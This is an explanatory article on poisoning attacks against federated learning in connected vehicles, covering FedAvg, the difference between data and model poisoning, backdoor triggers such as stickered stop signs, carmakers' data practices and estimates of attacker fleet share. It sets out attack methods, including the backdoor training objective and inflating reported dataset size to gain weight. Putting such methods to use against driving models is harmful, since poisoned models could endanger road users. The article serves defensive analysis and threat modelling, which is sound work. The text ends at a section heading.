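# Model poisoning in federated learning across connected vehicles

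## How vehicles train a shared model, and what it means to poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate machines. Each machine trains its own copy of the model and sends only the changes to a central server, which averages them into a new version for everyone. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a Google paper written with phones in mind, introduced the name and the standard method. Researchers have since proposed it for connected vehicles, meaning cars with a data link to the outside. In a poisoning attack, someone who controls a few of the cars, or just the data they train on, corrupts the model that every car then receives.

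The model is usually a neural network, which can be treated here as a long list of numbers called parameters. For example, the network might take in a camera image and output the type of road sign in it. To train it, a program runs examples through the network, compares the outputs with the correct answers, called labels, and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. The program then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, gives this direction.

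### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round into five steps, which apply to cars with little change.

The server first selects its clients, the participants that will train in that round. A phone typically qualifies when it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi; the equivalent for a car is being parked on a home charger. The server then sends each selected car the current parameters and a training program. Each car runs the program on its own recordings, often for several passes, and returns its update, which is the difference between the parameters it ended with and the ones it received. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the shared model, and starts the next round with a new selection of cars. Cars do not drive with the half-trained model, because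 release to users is a separate step that comes after testing. For phone applications, Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds per model as typical orders of magnitude.

The standard rule for combining the results is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that car $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total over all cars in the round. A car with twice the data gets twice the weight. The server gets the same new model whether it averages the cars' models or averages their updates and adds that average to the old model.

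Suppose three cars take part, with 600, 300 and 100 images, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a parameter starts the round at 2.00 and the cars return 2.10, 1.90 and 2.50, its new value is 0.6 × 2.10 + 0.3 × 1.90 + 0.1 × 2.50 = 2.08. Equivalently, the cars' updates are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.50, and their weighted average is +0.08. The server calculates this average for every parameter in the network.

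The car with the fewest images contributed 0.05 of that movement, nearly as much as the car with the most (0.06), because its change was so large. Plain FedAvg does not limit the size of a change, which robust aggregation rules aim to do. The cars also report their own image counts. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a compromised client can lie about the size of its dataset to gain weight in the average. If the third car claimed 1,000 images instead of 100, the new value would be about 2.28.

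Averaging two neural networks number by number can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues got a bad result when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random numbers. When the two networks shared a starting point, their average was better than either one. This is why the server sends every car the same model at the start of each round.

The method also has to cope with data that differ from client to client. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's examples are a random draw from one common pool. Cars' data are non-IID because one car drives in snow and another in a desert, and the loss on either car's recordings may be a very poor estimate of the loss over the whole fleet. Honest cars therefore send updates that push the model in different directions. The car that sent +0.50 above might be malicious, or it might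 be the only one of the three that drove in snow.

### Why anyone proposes this for cars

The usual argument for federated learning in vehicles is that it saves bandwidth. *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives a second-hand figure of 20 to 40 terabytes of raw data per vehicle per day. The amount must depend heavily on the sensors, but even 20 terabytes would need an uplink running at about 1.9 gigabits per second around the clock. Model updates are far smaller. One image network in the original FedAvg experiments has 1,663,370 parameters, which take up less than 7 megabytes at four bytes each. Driving networks are a good deal bigger, but nowhere near terabytes. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because a company can instead select the interesting recordings, send only those and train on its own computers (centralized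 upload). Whether carmakers do that or train in the vehicles is a separate question.

The company also no longer needs to store the fleet's video, but each car has to keep its own recordings until it has trained on them.

Privacy laws also constrain the collection of camera footage and location traces, which reveal where people go and how they behave. Chellapandi and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as an example. Leaving the recordings in the car helps, but it doesn't settle the legal question by itself, because the update the car computes from them can leak some of their content.

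A less discussed problem is where the labels come from. On a phone keyboard, the user supplies the label by typing the next word. Some driving tasks also produce their own labels. The human driver's steering gives the correct steering angle, and a car can check its prediction of another car's path by recording where that car went over the next few seconds. Road signs and pedestrians are harder because drivers don't annotate what they pass. A larger network could label the recordings, or the car could look the sign up on a map or treat braking to a halt as evidence of a stop sign. Each of these methods makes mistakes and gives an attacker something to tamper with. Research can avoid the problem by dividing an already labelled public dataset among simulated cars; two of the traffic-sign studies that Chellapandi and colleagues list use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. An assessment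 of a real proposal should therefore cover who or what does the labelling.

### Cars as clients, or data centres as clients

The clients could also be several carmakers training a model together, or one carmaker's data centres in different countries, each using recordings that cars had already uploaded. This is cross-silo federated learning. Avent and colleagues describe it as having roughly 2 to 100 clients, each with a known identity, almost always available and able to take part in every round. Training in the cars themselves is cross-device federated learning, where the clients may number in the millions or more, a given client will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of those selected drop out before finishing.

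An attacker who controls one client may have little influence in the cross-device setting but enormous influence in the cross-silo one. However, a compromised car is a client only in the cross-device setting. Where the clients are data centres, the car can do harm only through the recordings it uploads.

### Poisoning the data and poisoning the update

The server receives each car's update, or only the sum of the updates if the system uses secure aggregation, along with the image count the car reports. It does not receive the images or labels, and it cannot observe the training, so if every stop sign in a car's memory were labelled "speed limit 80", nothing the server holds would show this directly. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the frameworks of the time also did not verify that a client had trained correctly.

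An attacker can poison the shared model in two ways. Data poisoning means changing a client's examples or labels and then letting the normal training program run. Model poisoning means choosing or altering the update itself. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) separates them by the access each requires. Data poisoning only requires influence over the client's data, while model poisoning requires breaking into the device. In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who has broken in controls the local data, the training procedure, its learning rate and number of passes, and the finished parameters before they leave the device, and can change all of these from one round to the next.

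Some attacks alter both the training data and the training procedure. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the malicious client edits some of its images and also trains with its own loss function. Because the client no longer runs the prescribed training, the attack counts as model poisoning.

A client that controls its update can imitate any data poisoning by training on the poisoned data and sending the result. Data poisoning can't imitate every update, because the training program computes the update from the data, and some updates can't be produced by any data. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(*x*, *y*), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to *x* is 1 or 0 whatever the inputs, and the average over many examples always lies between those values. No choice of data can therefore yield a slope of 10, though a client that writes its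 own update can simply enter that number. An attacker who can only flip labels on existing images can produce even fewer updates, and *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) compares the gradients available to that attacker with the full space available to one who writes gradients directly.

It is less clear how much the difference between model poisoning and data poisoning matters in practice. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal result. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) then proved that data poisoning can be as strong under certain conditions. If a client can steer the shared model to a target by sending fabricated gradients that settle down over time, a dataset exists that brings the model as close to that target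 as the attacker likes. The conditions are demanding because the loss must be convex, which roughly means it has no low points other than the lowest one, and the loss of a driving network is not. Each user must also keep a personal model tied to the shared one, and must be sure of getting the personal model they want by supplying enough data. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2024) extended the idea to neural networks and showed that, in a worst case, poisoned data can mimic malicious gradients well enough to ruin a model. Data poisoning is therefore not harmless, though this result concerns general damage and leaves open whether data can match every backdoor.

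### What the attacker wants from the model

Untargeted damage makes the model worse overall. For example, a sign recognizer might begin to confuse signs of every type. One crude method is label flipping, which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines as altering the labels while leaving the data unchanged. With ten sign types numbered 0 to 9, a compromised car might relabel every 0 as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on.

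Targeted label flipping applies the same method to one class. The compromised cars label their stop signs as speed limit signs and leave their other labels unchanged. If the attack works, every car with the shared model misclassifies ordinary stop signs on any road.

A backdoor is a narrower attack, in which the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or kind of scene that the attacker picked in advance. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a sign detector works normally except that it mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed limit sign. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine a car that mistakes a particular advertisement for a stop sign. The attacker then doesn't need to alter anything on the road, because the advertisement is already on billboards. Much backdoor research uses triggers that exist only as altered pixels in the digital image. These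 are of little use on the road to an attacker who can't access the camera feed and so needs a trigger that the camera can see.

Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish between them, so it helps to check whether a result about "targeted" attacks involves a trigger.

### The two basic measures

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model produces the output the attacker chose; for a backdoor, those inputs contain the trigger. If a model correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 sign images without the trigger, its clean accuracy is 95%. If it misclassifies 180 of 200 stop signs bearing a trigger sticker as speed limit signs, the attack success rate is 90%.

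Both numbers can be high at once, for a simple reason: the clean test contains no stickers, so the backdoor never fires during it. The attacker also works to keep things that way. Nguyen and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a sum of two losses to minimize together, which in slightly fuller notation is

$$\sum_{i} L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j} L\big(f(\varphi(x_j)),\, \tau(y_j)\big)$$

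where $f$ is the model, $L$ the loss, $\varphi$ adds the trigger to an image and $\tau$ swaps the true label for the attacker's. The left-hand sum rewards correct answers on clean images and the right-hand sum rewards the attacker's answer on triggered ones. A large network can usually satisfy both, since the trigger itself tells the two kinds of image apart.

Targeted label flipping is easier to spot, though overall accuracy can hide it. If stop signs make up 3% of the test images and the model gets every one of them wrong, its accuracy on stop signs falls to zero, but those errors lower overall accuracy by at most three percentage points.

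An attack success rate also needs a baseline, because a sticker covers part of the sign and even an unpoisoned model will misclassify some stickered signs. A steering model outputs an angle rather than a class, so experimenters have to decide how large a deviation counts as a success, and the rate they report depends on that threshold.

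## Finding out whether a carmaker trains in its vehicles or uploads their data

A compromised car can send a poisoned model update only to a company that accepts model updates from cars. Tesla, Rivian, Volkswagen and BMW all describe collecting recordings from customers' cars instead, and Rivian also says that it trains its driving model outside the vehicle. NVIDIA, which supplies chips and software for automated driving, builds driving models by federated learning, but its clients are training systems rather than cars. Examples of training inside the vehicle come from research papers, student projects and a trial with radio-controlled cars.

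### Four questions for any company

The answers to four questions show which arrangement a company uses:

1. What leaves the car: video clips, statistics (such as a count of hard braking) or model updates?
2. Where does the training computation run?
3. If the training is federated, who are the clients?
4. Is the system a product, a pilot or a paper?

A carmaker could upload video to train its road-sign network while its cars train a battery model themselves, so it's worth asking about each machine-learning model separately.

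A car can run a model without training it. Mercedes-Benz plans to put Liquid AI's speech models into its North American cars from the second half of 2026 so that voice control works without a cloud connection, as Collision Repair Mag's *AI Drive* reports. A car can do that with a finished model whose parameters never change. The terms "on-device" and "edge" AI often mean only that a model runs in the car, which is easy to mistake for training it there.

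The term "fleet learning" is also an unreliable guide, because Tesla uses it for uploading clips, while Zenseact, Volvo Cars' driving-software subsidiary, uses it for a federated learning project.

A privacy notice is fairly good evidence of what a company collects, since customers and regulators can hold the company to it, but weaker evidence of what its engineers do with the data afterwards. A patent shows a design that the company wanted to protect but may never have built. Firms that sell federated learning software have an interest in making federated learning sound common.

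### How centralized upload works

A Tesla patent, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), describes the process in unusual detail. It starts with a driving network that handles some situation badly, such as the exit of a tunnel. Engineers gather a small set of images with and without tunnel exits, perhaps a hundred or a thousand. They run the images through the driving network and train a small classifier to recognize tunnel exits from the output of one of the network's intermediate layers. Karpathy calls this a "trigger classifier", a term unrelated to backdoor triggers.

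The company then sends the classifier to its cars over the air, without changing the driving software. The classifier adds little computation because the driving network already computes the intermediate numbers. It scores the camera images, and the car keeps a recording if the score passes a threshold and certain other conditions hold. Those conditions might concern the car's location or whether the driver-assistance system has just disengaged, and they might also limit collection to one recording every 30 minutes.

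The car uploads the recording over Wi-Fi or a cellular connection. It can attach the location, time of day, speed, steering angle and braking. The company reviews and annotates the recording, adds it to the training set, trains a new model on its own computers and sends that model to the fleet as a software update. The car runs a neural network to choose the recording but does not train one.

The patent application dates from September 2019, and the European Patent Office granted the patent in May 2025. The patent doesn't prove what Tesla does now, although it fits well with what Tesla tells its customers.

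### What the carmakers disclose

According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, a car by default processes its camera data without sending them to the company, but two kinds of camera recording can leave it. A collision or airbag deployment produces a safety-event clip, which carries the vehicle's identification number. "Fleet Learning" clips show features such as lane lines, street signs and traffic lights. They last at most 30 seconds, and the owner has to opt in to sharing them. Tesla says it does not link them to the owner or the vehicle. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* gives a clip's size as several megabytes. An older investigation, IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard*, described a similar routine in which the car uploaded snapshots over wi-fi and then deleted its own copies.

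So video clips leave the car, and the patent suggests that training happens on Tesla's own computers. The notice doesn't rule out other arrangements, because it lists only the recordings a car may send, and a model update isn't a recording.

Rivian gives the clearest answer. It uploads vehicle data and trains centrally, for a product already on the road. Its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, told Fortune (2025) that the company uses events from the fleet to "train our large model offline before distilling the model back down into the vehicle". Distilling means training a smaller model, which fits on the car's computer, to imitate the larger one. Rivian also says that its cars send "pre-tagged instances" to the Rivian Cloud, where software organizes and labels them automatically. The automatic labelling matters for poisoning because a person may never look at a given clip.

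Volkswagen's programme is newer. Volkswagen Group's press release *Learning from Data* (September 26, 2024) announced that the group's brands would use sensor data, and now also image data, from customers' cars to improve driver assistance. Škoda (2026) announced in January that the group aimed to extend the programme from Germany to around 40 European countries. The rollout was to start with Volkswagen passenger cars, followed by CUPRA, Škoda, Volkswagen's commercial vehicles, Audi and Porsche. Customers have to consent, and they receive the improvements as software updates. On its British website, Volkswagen calls the feature a "data upload", which owners can switch on or off in the privacy settings.

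Those statements show what leaves the car, but we can only infer from them that training happens on the company's computers. A related project by Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, supports that inference. Mobility Global reports that they trained their jointly developed driving software on data from development vehicles and from up to 1,500 vehicles in the fleets of logistics, leasing and service companies. An attacker targeting software trained that way would need access to one of those vehicles, and a customer's car would be no use.

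BMW began collecting video with its Operating System X, introduced in models from November 2025. According to BMW Group, the cars continuously overwrite their recordings and permanently save a short sequence only after a defined safety-relevant event. The customer must have consented. BMW says the purpose is to analyse the traffic situation during development. This suggests that the sequences reach its engineers, but it doesn't show where any training runs.

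In contrast, Metavert's *Data Privacy in Automotive AI* says that BMW and Bosch deploy federated learning in which each vehicle improves pedestrian-detection and lane-keeping models on its own sensor data, but it cites no source. The claim could still be true, since a company can both collect clips and train in its cars, but using it as evidence would require a statement from BMW or Bosch, or a technical description that names the models and vehicles.

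This comparison does not cover General Motors, Waymo, Mobileye, the Chinese makers, Mercedes-Benz's handling of driving data, or what Toyota and Ford now do in their road cars. Their omission is not evidence of what they do. The same four questions apply to them, and a privacy notice is usually the quickest place to start.

### NVIDIA's federated platform

NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* is the most detailed published account of federated learning in use for driving models. It is dated October 24, 2024 in *Federated Learning*, NVIDIA's list of its posts on the subject. The list runs to September 2026 and has no other title about vehicles, so the post's figures are two years old.

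The deployment described in the post is cross-silo federated learning with two clients, the fewest possible. Both clients run on machine-learning training systems that process recordings from many vehicles. The server runs on Amazon's public cloud in Japan, and a second server in Hong Kong is for development and testing. A reader who saw only the post's opening would conclude that the cars are the clients, because it describes in general terms autonomous vehicles that train algorithms together on locally collected data.

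The server doesn't average the clients' models as FedAvg does. It uses cyclic weight transfer, which NVIDIA also calls a round-robin workflow. One client trains the model on its data and returns it, the server passes the result to the other client, and that client continues from where the first one stopped. If $T_A(w)$ stands for the parameters that client A produces by training from $w$, and $T_B$ likewise for client B, one full cycle is

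$$w_{t+1} = T_B\big(T_A(w_t)\big)$$

Suppose a parameter starts at 2.00. Client A moves it to 2.10, and client B then moves it from there to 2.04, its value at the end of the cycle. NVIDIA chose this method to keep the clients' gradients from conflicting, and because it had few clients, each with a lot of data.

That choice changes the poisoning problem because updates arrive one at a time, while many robust aggregation rules compare updates that arrive together. The updates also aren't averaged, so a poisoned one isn't diluted, although the other client's training may undo part of it. NVIDIA does not discuss malicious clients in the post.

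Most of the difficulties it discusses are practical. NVIDIA's driving teams already had a training infrastructure that was not built for federated learning, and too many teams depended on it for it to be replaced. Local training therefore continued as before, and a connector passed the parameters to NVIDIA FLARE, the company's open-source federated learning software. An outside party managed the private data centre that held the training data, so every configuration change needed several approvals. Training could last days or weeks, and some jobs failed for no apparent reason until engineers traced the problem to network outages of 5 to 10 minutes and added a way to resume.

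By October 2024 the platform had been in production for over a year, its users had grown from 2 data scientists to about 30, and the team had trained and released a dozen models. These include networks for traffic lights and signs, the car's path, obstacles detected by radar, the movement of other road users and barriers in car parks. NVIDIA says that most perform at least as well as locally trained models, but gives no figures. In its one example, a model trained in the United States recognized a sign only as a whole, while the federated model also read the individual labels on it, 80 and 12. The company seems to have adopted the method widely, since NVIDIA's biography of the engineering manager who invented it, *Allen Shen*, calls it a standard in releasing the company's driving models.

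NVIDIA's main motive was data-transfer law. It cites China's Personal Information Protection Law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and similar rules in Korea as strict limits on moving data across borders. NVIDIA also wanted one global model, because a separate model for each country would require more regulatory approvals, and it hoped to learn from rare situations that don't occur in every country.

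A law against moving recordings abroad is a reason to train in each country, but a data centre in each country is enough for that, so the law gives no reason to train in each car. Privacy rules within a country might give one, but Volkswagen's programme suggests that a carmaker can upload images in Europe if it obtains consent. The legal pressure that carmakers most often cite therefore favours using a few data centres as clients rather than millions of cars.

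### Research projects and pilots

Volvo Cars and Zenseact have taken part in more of the public research on in-car training than the other carmakers discussed here. AI Sweden's *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data* describes a master's thesis at Zenseact by Yazan Ghafir and Alexander Viala Bellander, which addressed the labelling problem in two tasks. The first was to mark which pixels of a camera image show drivable road. For this, the students used semi-supervised learning, in which a small labelled set guides training on a much larger unlabelled one. The second was to predict the car's own path, with the human driver's actual path as the label. The students considered the results promising. Their data came from Zenseact's public dataset, which researchers have since also used to test attacks.

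The "cars" in AI Sweden's *Fleet Learning Örebro* were 40 simulated clients, among which four students divided a single dataset. Splitting the data by geography was more realistic than splitting it at random and gave a lower loss, although it left some clients with far more images than others. The students got their two best results by giving every client the same mix of normal, wet and snowy roads, which no real fleet would have. This gave a loss of 2.08, or 1.89 without the images from Great Britain, where cars drive on the left. They don't say whether they also removed the British images from the test set, which would have made the test easier.

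The thesis helped inspire a larger project by Volvo Cars, Zenseact and AI Sweden, which received 5.5 million kronor from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency. The grant shows serious interest, but it doesn't show that Volvo trains models in customers' cars. Volvo does its ordinary training on data-centre hardware. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Scales AI-Driven Vehicle Platforms* (2025) reports that Volvo Cars and Zenseact train models on NVIDIA's DGX systems.

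Havers, Papatriantafilou and colleagues (2022), a team of two Volvo employees and two Chalmers University researchers, wrote in *Proposing a Framework for Evaluating Learning Strategies in Vehicular CPSs* that carmakers usually train centrally. They explained that so much of the work on decentralized learning stays in simulation because testing it directly in the fleet would be costly, risky and impractical, given the complexity and safety requirements of on-board software. They proposed a simulator that replays real vehicle movements, including when a driver switches the car off during training. Zhang (2022) also used simulations in a Chalmers thesis, *Towards Real-World Federated Learning*, with steering-angle prediction as one of the cases.

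Ford's contribution concerns driver behaviour rather than road-scene recognition. In *Turn Signal Prediction*, Doomra, Kohli and Athavale (2020) trained a network to predict whether the turn signal should be left, right or off a second later, based on speed, steering angle, pedal positions and similar signals. The driver's own use of the turn signal was the label. The data comprised about 8 million training points from 66 vehicles, each treated as one simulated client. The best federated model reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the best centrally trained one, but did worse on right turns alone, with 82.3% against 86.5%. Accuracy matched the best results when 25 vehicles took part in each round, but sometimes fell with only 10.

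Doomra and colleagues present federated learning as a way to keep data in the vehicle, but Ford already held all the study's data centrally, and the experiment ran on Ford's computers. They named a trial with real devices as the next phase and the effect of adversaries as a question for later.

Toyota and FedML, a vendor of federated learning software, tested federated learning with radio-controlled cars on an indoor course. Each car had a small computer that collected data and trained a model of battery range. The Automotive Edge Computing Consortium (AECC), an industry group, published the trial in *Distributed Battery Electric Vehicle (BEV) Range Estimation via Personalized Federated Learning* (2024).

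| | Central training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 6 min 8 s | 2 min 52 s |
| Test loss (lower is better) | 0.0025 | 0.0028 |
| Intensive processor use | 152.88 s | 17.01 s on the server; 117.95 s for all vehicles |
| Data transferred | 274.69 MB | 7.9 MB; 20.66 MB for all vehicles |

When each of the three vehicles then trained further on its own data, the losses fell to between 0.0020 and 0.0023. AECC advertises a nearly tenfold reduction in the use of network and computing resources. Network use did fall about thirteenfold, even counting all the vehicles, but most of the computing moved from the server into the cars. The partners planned to expand to at least 100 vehicles on a harder laboratory course.

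Batteries are a natural early use of federated learning because the car itself measures the correct answers and the models can be small. *Automotive Battery Thermal Management by Federated Learning Methodology* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes using it on a low-cost microcontroller to detect thermal runaway, the overheating that can set a battery on fire. A project listed by the software vendor Flower detects drowsy drivers. *Proof of concept (PoC) of use of federated learning in connected vehicles* (2026), from the European research partnership SNS JU, concerns traffic management and driving behaviour. Another use is intrusion detection, in which a model monitors a car's internal network for signs of tampering, but the evidence above has no bearing on whether carmakers train such models in their cars.

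Evidence about one of these uses doesn't apply to the others. For example, evidence that cars help train a range estimator or a thermal-runaway detector doesn't show whether the network that reads stop signs accepts updates from cars. The consequences of an attack also differ. A poisoned range estimate could strand a driver, while a poisoned thermal-runaway detector could miss a fire.

Vendors' pages blur these distinctions. Flower presents federated learning as a way for autonomous vehicles to train together, but its driving examples are research on Zenseact's dataset, including the master's thesis. *Federated learning for automotive*, from the Swedish engineering consultancy Semcon, describes an investigation for an unnamed global carmaker and acknowledges that most data still go to a central server. Solooki's *From Pilot to Production*, written for the vendor Rhino Federated Computing,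 says that most federated learning projects in transport remain pilots and rarely reach production across a fleet. Rhino sells help with moving from pilot to production, so it gains from describing a gap. But it also has good reason to cite large deployments and names none, which is consistent with the rest of the public record.

### What a compromised car can do under each arrangement

When cars upload their data to the carmaker, a compromised car controls its recordings and the measurements attached to them. It could send an altered image of a stop sign, or a genuine image with a false speed. It cannot choose a gradient, because the carmaker computes the gradients. The attack is therefore data poisoning, and it has the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues described.

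The company also has the recording, so it can look for signs of editing, compare the stop sign with a map or with other cars' images of the same junction, and have a person relabel it. It decides how many clips from one car to use and how much weight to give them. If it discovers a problem later, it can still examine the clip.

The company can do these things, but it may not do them at the scale of a fleet. If people label every image, a car that films a stickered stop sign only supplies a correctly labelled picture of a stop sign with a sticker. If software infers labels from how the car moved, the attacker may control the label too. A compromised car could report that it passed the stickered sign without braking, and the software might treat that as evidence that there was no stop sign. Carmakers seldom describe the checks that determine whether such a clip is kept for training.

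Limits on the number of clips have a similar weakness. A limit of one recording every 30 minutes lets a car that drives an hour a day send about two clips a day, or some 730 a year. A compromised car can ignore a limit set in its own software, so the server has to enforce it too, which requires knowing which clips come from the same car. Tesla's promise not to link fleet-learning clips to a vehicle is good for privacy, but unless Tesla keeps some temporary identifier, it would also make it harder to cap one car's contribution or to find the other clips from a car that sent a forged one.

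When a carmaker trains in its vehicles, an attacker who controls a car can write the model update directly, which is model poisoning. The company can measure the update's size and compare it with others, but it receives no images to inspect. Checks on images and labels can only help if they run inside the car, which the attacker controls.

The advantage is not unlimited, because one car's update competes with many others and the company can still test the finished model before release.

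NVIDIA's arrangement combines both approaches. A car can poison only the recordings it contributes, and the local training system can inspect those as it could under centralized upload. An attacker would need to control one of the two training systems to choose the update. That is presumably much harder than breaking into a car and would give the attacker far more influence, since each system is half of the federation.

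In defending a system like the one Rivian describes, the first concerns are therefore where clips come from, how they are labelled and how much one car can contribute. Aggregation rules become relevant once cars or data centres return model updates.

### Why outsiders can't easily check

Modern cars encrypt the data they send. Help Net Security's *Some car apps are slipping owners' data to big tech companies* reports that researchers at Northeastern University, working with Consumer Reports, tested 21 cars from 19 brands. They connected each car that supported wi-fi to their own access point and logged its traffic for 30 minutes while it was parked and untouched, 30 minutes while someone used its doors and menus, and 15 minutes while it was driven on private roads.

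To read the traffic, the team replaced the genuine certificates, the digital credentials that identify a server, with its own. Every car rejected the substitutes, which is good security, so the researchers could see only the addresses the cars contacted and the volume and timing of the traffic. For most cars, they could not intercept the cellular connection at all. They drove 11 electric cars into a tent that blocks mobile signals to see whether traffic would move to wi-fi, and seven then contacted additional destinations. The researchers call their results a lower bound.

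The study looked for advertising and tracking companies, not federated learning, but it shows the difficulties an outside test would face. Size alone would not identify an update. Tesla's clips are several megabytes, about as large as an update to a small image network. NVIDIA mentions a 200-megabyte driving model, which would stand out more, though a batch of clips could be just as large. A car in a federated system would have to download the current model before training, but cars also download maps and software. If in-car training runs overnight on a home charger, a 75-minute test could easily miss it.

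Examining the software on the car's computer would be more informative, because a car that trains needs stored examples and a program that computes gradients. Few outsiders can do this, and an over-the-air update could soon make their findings out of date.

Even public authorities may know little about a carmaker's data collection. When the European Commission answered a parliamentary question about Volkswagen's data collection in March 2025, Executive Vice-President Ribera (2025) referred to "the limited information available to the Commission" and said that the Commission would need an in-depth investigation to judge whether it broke competition rules.

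The lack of public evidence for in-car training doesn't prove that no carmaker does it, because a company could train a cabin or battery model in its vehicles without announcing it. A company's claim that it trains in its vehicles is equally hard to verify. An auditor or business customer with a right to ask should request the data-flow documents for each model and a written answer on whether any software in the car changes that model's parameters and sends the result back.

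## Estimating how many compromised vehicles an attacker needs

The percentage of the fleet that an attacker controls is a poor measure of the danger. A car can influence the model only in rounds when the server selects it, and its influence then depends on how much weight its update carries. Four compromised cars in a small trial may take part in most rounds, while a hundred in a national fleet may be left out of most.

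### What to specify about the attacker

A threat model is the set of assumptions a defender makes about what the attacker controls and knows. For poisoning, it has to include the number of vehicles the attacker controls (*m*), the fleet size (*N*), the number of vehicles the server selects per round (*n*) and the number of rounds (*T*).

The estimate also has to include the weight of each update. With equal weights, one car in a round of 1,000 has 0.1% of the total. FedAvg weights each update by the car's reported image count, so a car that falsely claims 100 times the average gets about 9%. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), a defence for models that classify road conditions, gives every accepted update the same weight so that such a claim gains nothing.

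An attacker's knowledge depends on their access. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that an attacker who only tampers with a car's data never sees the model during training. Querying the finished model that the car drives with doesn't help. An attacker who has broken into cars sees the current parameters whenever the server selects one of those cars. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that both attackers know the server's rule for combining updates and can pool data from the clients they control, but cannot read other clients' data.

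### The share of the fleet and the share of a round

Take a trial with 40 cars, of which 4 are compromised, and a server that picks 10 at random for each round. The server leaves out 30 cars, so the first compromised car misses the round with probability 30/40. If it does, 29 of the other 39 cars also miss the round, so the second compromised car misses it with probability 29/39. Continuing through all four gives

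$$P(\text{no attacker}) = \frac{30}{40}\times\frac{29}{39}\times\frac{28}{38}\times\frac{27}{37} \approx 0.30$$

About 70% of rounds therefore contain at least one attacker.

In a fleet of 1,000,000 cars with 100 compromised and 1,000 selected per round, each car has a 0.1% chance of selection. The fleet is so large that these chances are practically independent. The probability that none of the 100 compromised cars is selected in a round is therefore 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so about 9.5% of rounds include at least one compromised car.

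The average number of malicious updates per round is *n* × *m*/*N*. That is 1 in the trial and 0.1 in the large fleet, or 500 and 50 over 500 rounds. About 61 of the 100 compromised cars in the large fleet would never take part, since each one misses all 500 rounds with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰.

On average, the attacker's share of the updates in a round equals its share of the fleet, but single rounds can be far from that average. In the trial, the attacker holds 10% of the fleet but sends two or more of the ten updates in about 26% of rounds. A defence built to tolerate one malicious update in ten would face more than that in those rounds. In the large fleet, the attacker usually sends no updates in a round and occasionally sends one update out of a thousand.

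With equal weights, each malicious update counts for 1/*n* of its round, so the attacker's total weight over the whole training is

$$T \times n\,\frac{m}{N} \times \frac{1}{n} = T\,\frac{m}{N}$$

This equals 50 rounds of influence in the trial and 0.05 rounds in the large fleet. The number of cars per round cancels out, but it matters if an attacker can make a single update very large, because each selection is then another chance to do serious damage.

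These figures assume that the server picks from the whole fleet at random. In practice it picks from the cars that report themselves ready, for example because they are parked on a charger, and a compromised car can always claim to be ready. If only 10% of the honest cars are ready, the 100 compromised cars compete with about 100,000 others instead of a million. At least one of them is picked in about 63% of rounds, and together they contribute about 500 malicious updates instead of 50. A server can counter this by limiting how often each car takes part, if it can recognize the car.

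### What counts as a realistic share

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, objected to the numbers used in earlier research on untargeted attacks and their defences. That research typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, selected all of them in every round and assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of them. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

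They proposed much lower ceilings for training on users' devices. An attacker might tamper with the data of up to 0.1% of clients, or break into up to 0.01% and rewrite their updates. In a fleet of a million cars, those ceilings are 1,000 cars for data poisoning and 100 for model poisoning, so the large-fleet example above is at their limit for model poisoning. The ceilings come from surveys and discussions among practitioners, so they reflect expert judgement, not counts of real compromises.

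Their reasoning is mostly economic. Buying enough phones at around $25 each is expensive, and keeping control of many devices requires avoiding malware detection and keeping up with every change to the training software. People with those skills could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach a tenth of the clients could probably also reach the server, which is a different problem. The economic argument is weaker for an attacker who wants to cause crashes, although a car costs much more than $25.

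Other researchers still assume higher percentages of compromised clients. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) presents an untargeted attack that leaves a client's training examples unaltered and changes only which of them the client trains on. The paper describes its settings as those of production systems but allows the attacker up to 10% of clients, which would be 100,000 cars in a fleet of a million.

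### The experiments behind "highly robust"

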